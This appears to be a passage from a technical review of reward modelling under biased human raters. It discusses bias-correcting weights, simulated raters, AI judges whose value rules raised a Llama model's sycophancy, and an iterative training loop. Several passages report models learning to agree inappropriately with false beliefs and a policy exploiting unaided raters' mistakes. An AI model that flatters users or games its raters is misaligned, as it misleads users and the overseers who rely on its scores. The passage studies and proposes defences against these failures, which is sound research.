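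These results depend on how accurately the language model that estimates $D$ detects each bias. The method beat fixed reliability by more than 80 points on the 21 biases that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but gained at most one point on the four where its accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the model's judgments were reversed, and they chose $k$ and $\theta$ on labelled data. The correction therefore came from an outside standard, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result requires.

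The baselines used fixed and random reliabilities. A reward model trained only on the language model's verdicts would have been a useful addition, since those verdicts identified the less biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the simulated raters' choices contributed.

The method also doesn't produce a model of the raters. In the example with four raters, the formula gives a probability of 0.82 for choosing the correct answer and 0.46 for choosing the biased one, which add up to 1.28. This is harmless if $\rho$ is only a training weight, but the formula can't predict what a rater will do, because $\rho$ depends on the choice the rater has already made.

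Horter and colleagues worry that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences is paternalistic. They defend doing it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, which has a provable answer, but it would not justify discounting a preference for warmth or reassurance, because calling that preference a bias is itself a judgment about what people should want.

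Replacing the raters with AI judges doesn't avoid such decisions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against AI judges whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on rules that played those values down. The researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

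### Choosing a model for the job

A model used to forecast how users will vote, or to simulate raters when testing a training method, should keep the raters' biases. If the simulated rater always spotted factual errors, the test would miss the failures it is meant to find. Held-out probabilities and counterfactual pairs are the right way to check a rater model for these uses.

For ranking finished responses, it matters more whether the best response comes first. The developer should check the reward model against programs, verified facts or experts wherever these exist, and shouldn't count disagreement with mistaken raters as a failure. For a poem or a joke, there may be no better standard than what people like, and in that case a model of the raters is also a reasonable scoring function.

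Training a policy takes more steps:

1. Fit a model of the raters that has separate terms for suspected biases, so that the log-odds of a choice are the difference in value plus, say, a weight times the difference in length. The full formula predicts choices, and the analyst can test it against them.
2. Decide which terms to leave out of the training score, and publish the decision with the reasons for it. Removing the effect of screen position needs little defence, but removing a preference for warmth needs a good deal.
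3. Train the policy a moderate distance from its starting point, then collect new judgments of its own responses.
4. Refit the model to the new judgments and repeat.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from increasing. When a prompt contains a false belief and $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, it subtracts $\lambda \ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of every agreeing response. In the example where raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the correction is 0.405, which equals the advantage the raters gave agreement. The correction needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and it only returns sycophancy to the starting policy's 20%. It also wouldn't remove the bias towards comforting responses that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, because a response can comfort users without endorsing their beliefs.

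Repeating the cycle should help with responses that no rater has judged. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. But new ratings from the same unaided raters would still contain their shared biases. The developer should therefore have some raters judge the policy's responses unaided and others judge the same responses with fact-checking and more time. If the unaided raters like each new version more while the others like it less, the policy is probably exploiting the unaided raters' mistakes, and the developer should stop training on those scores.
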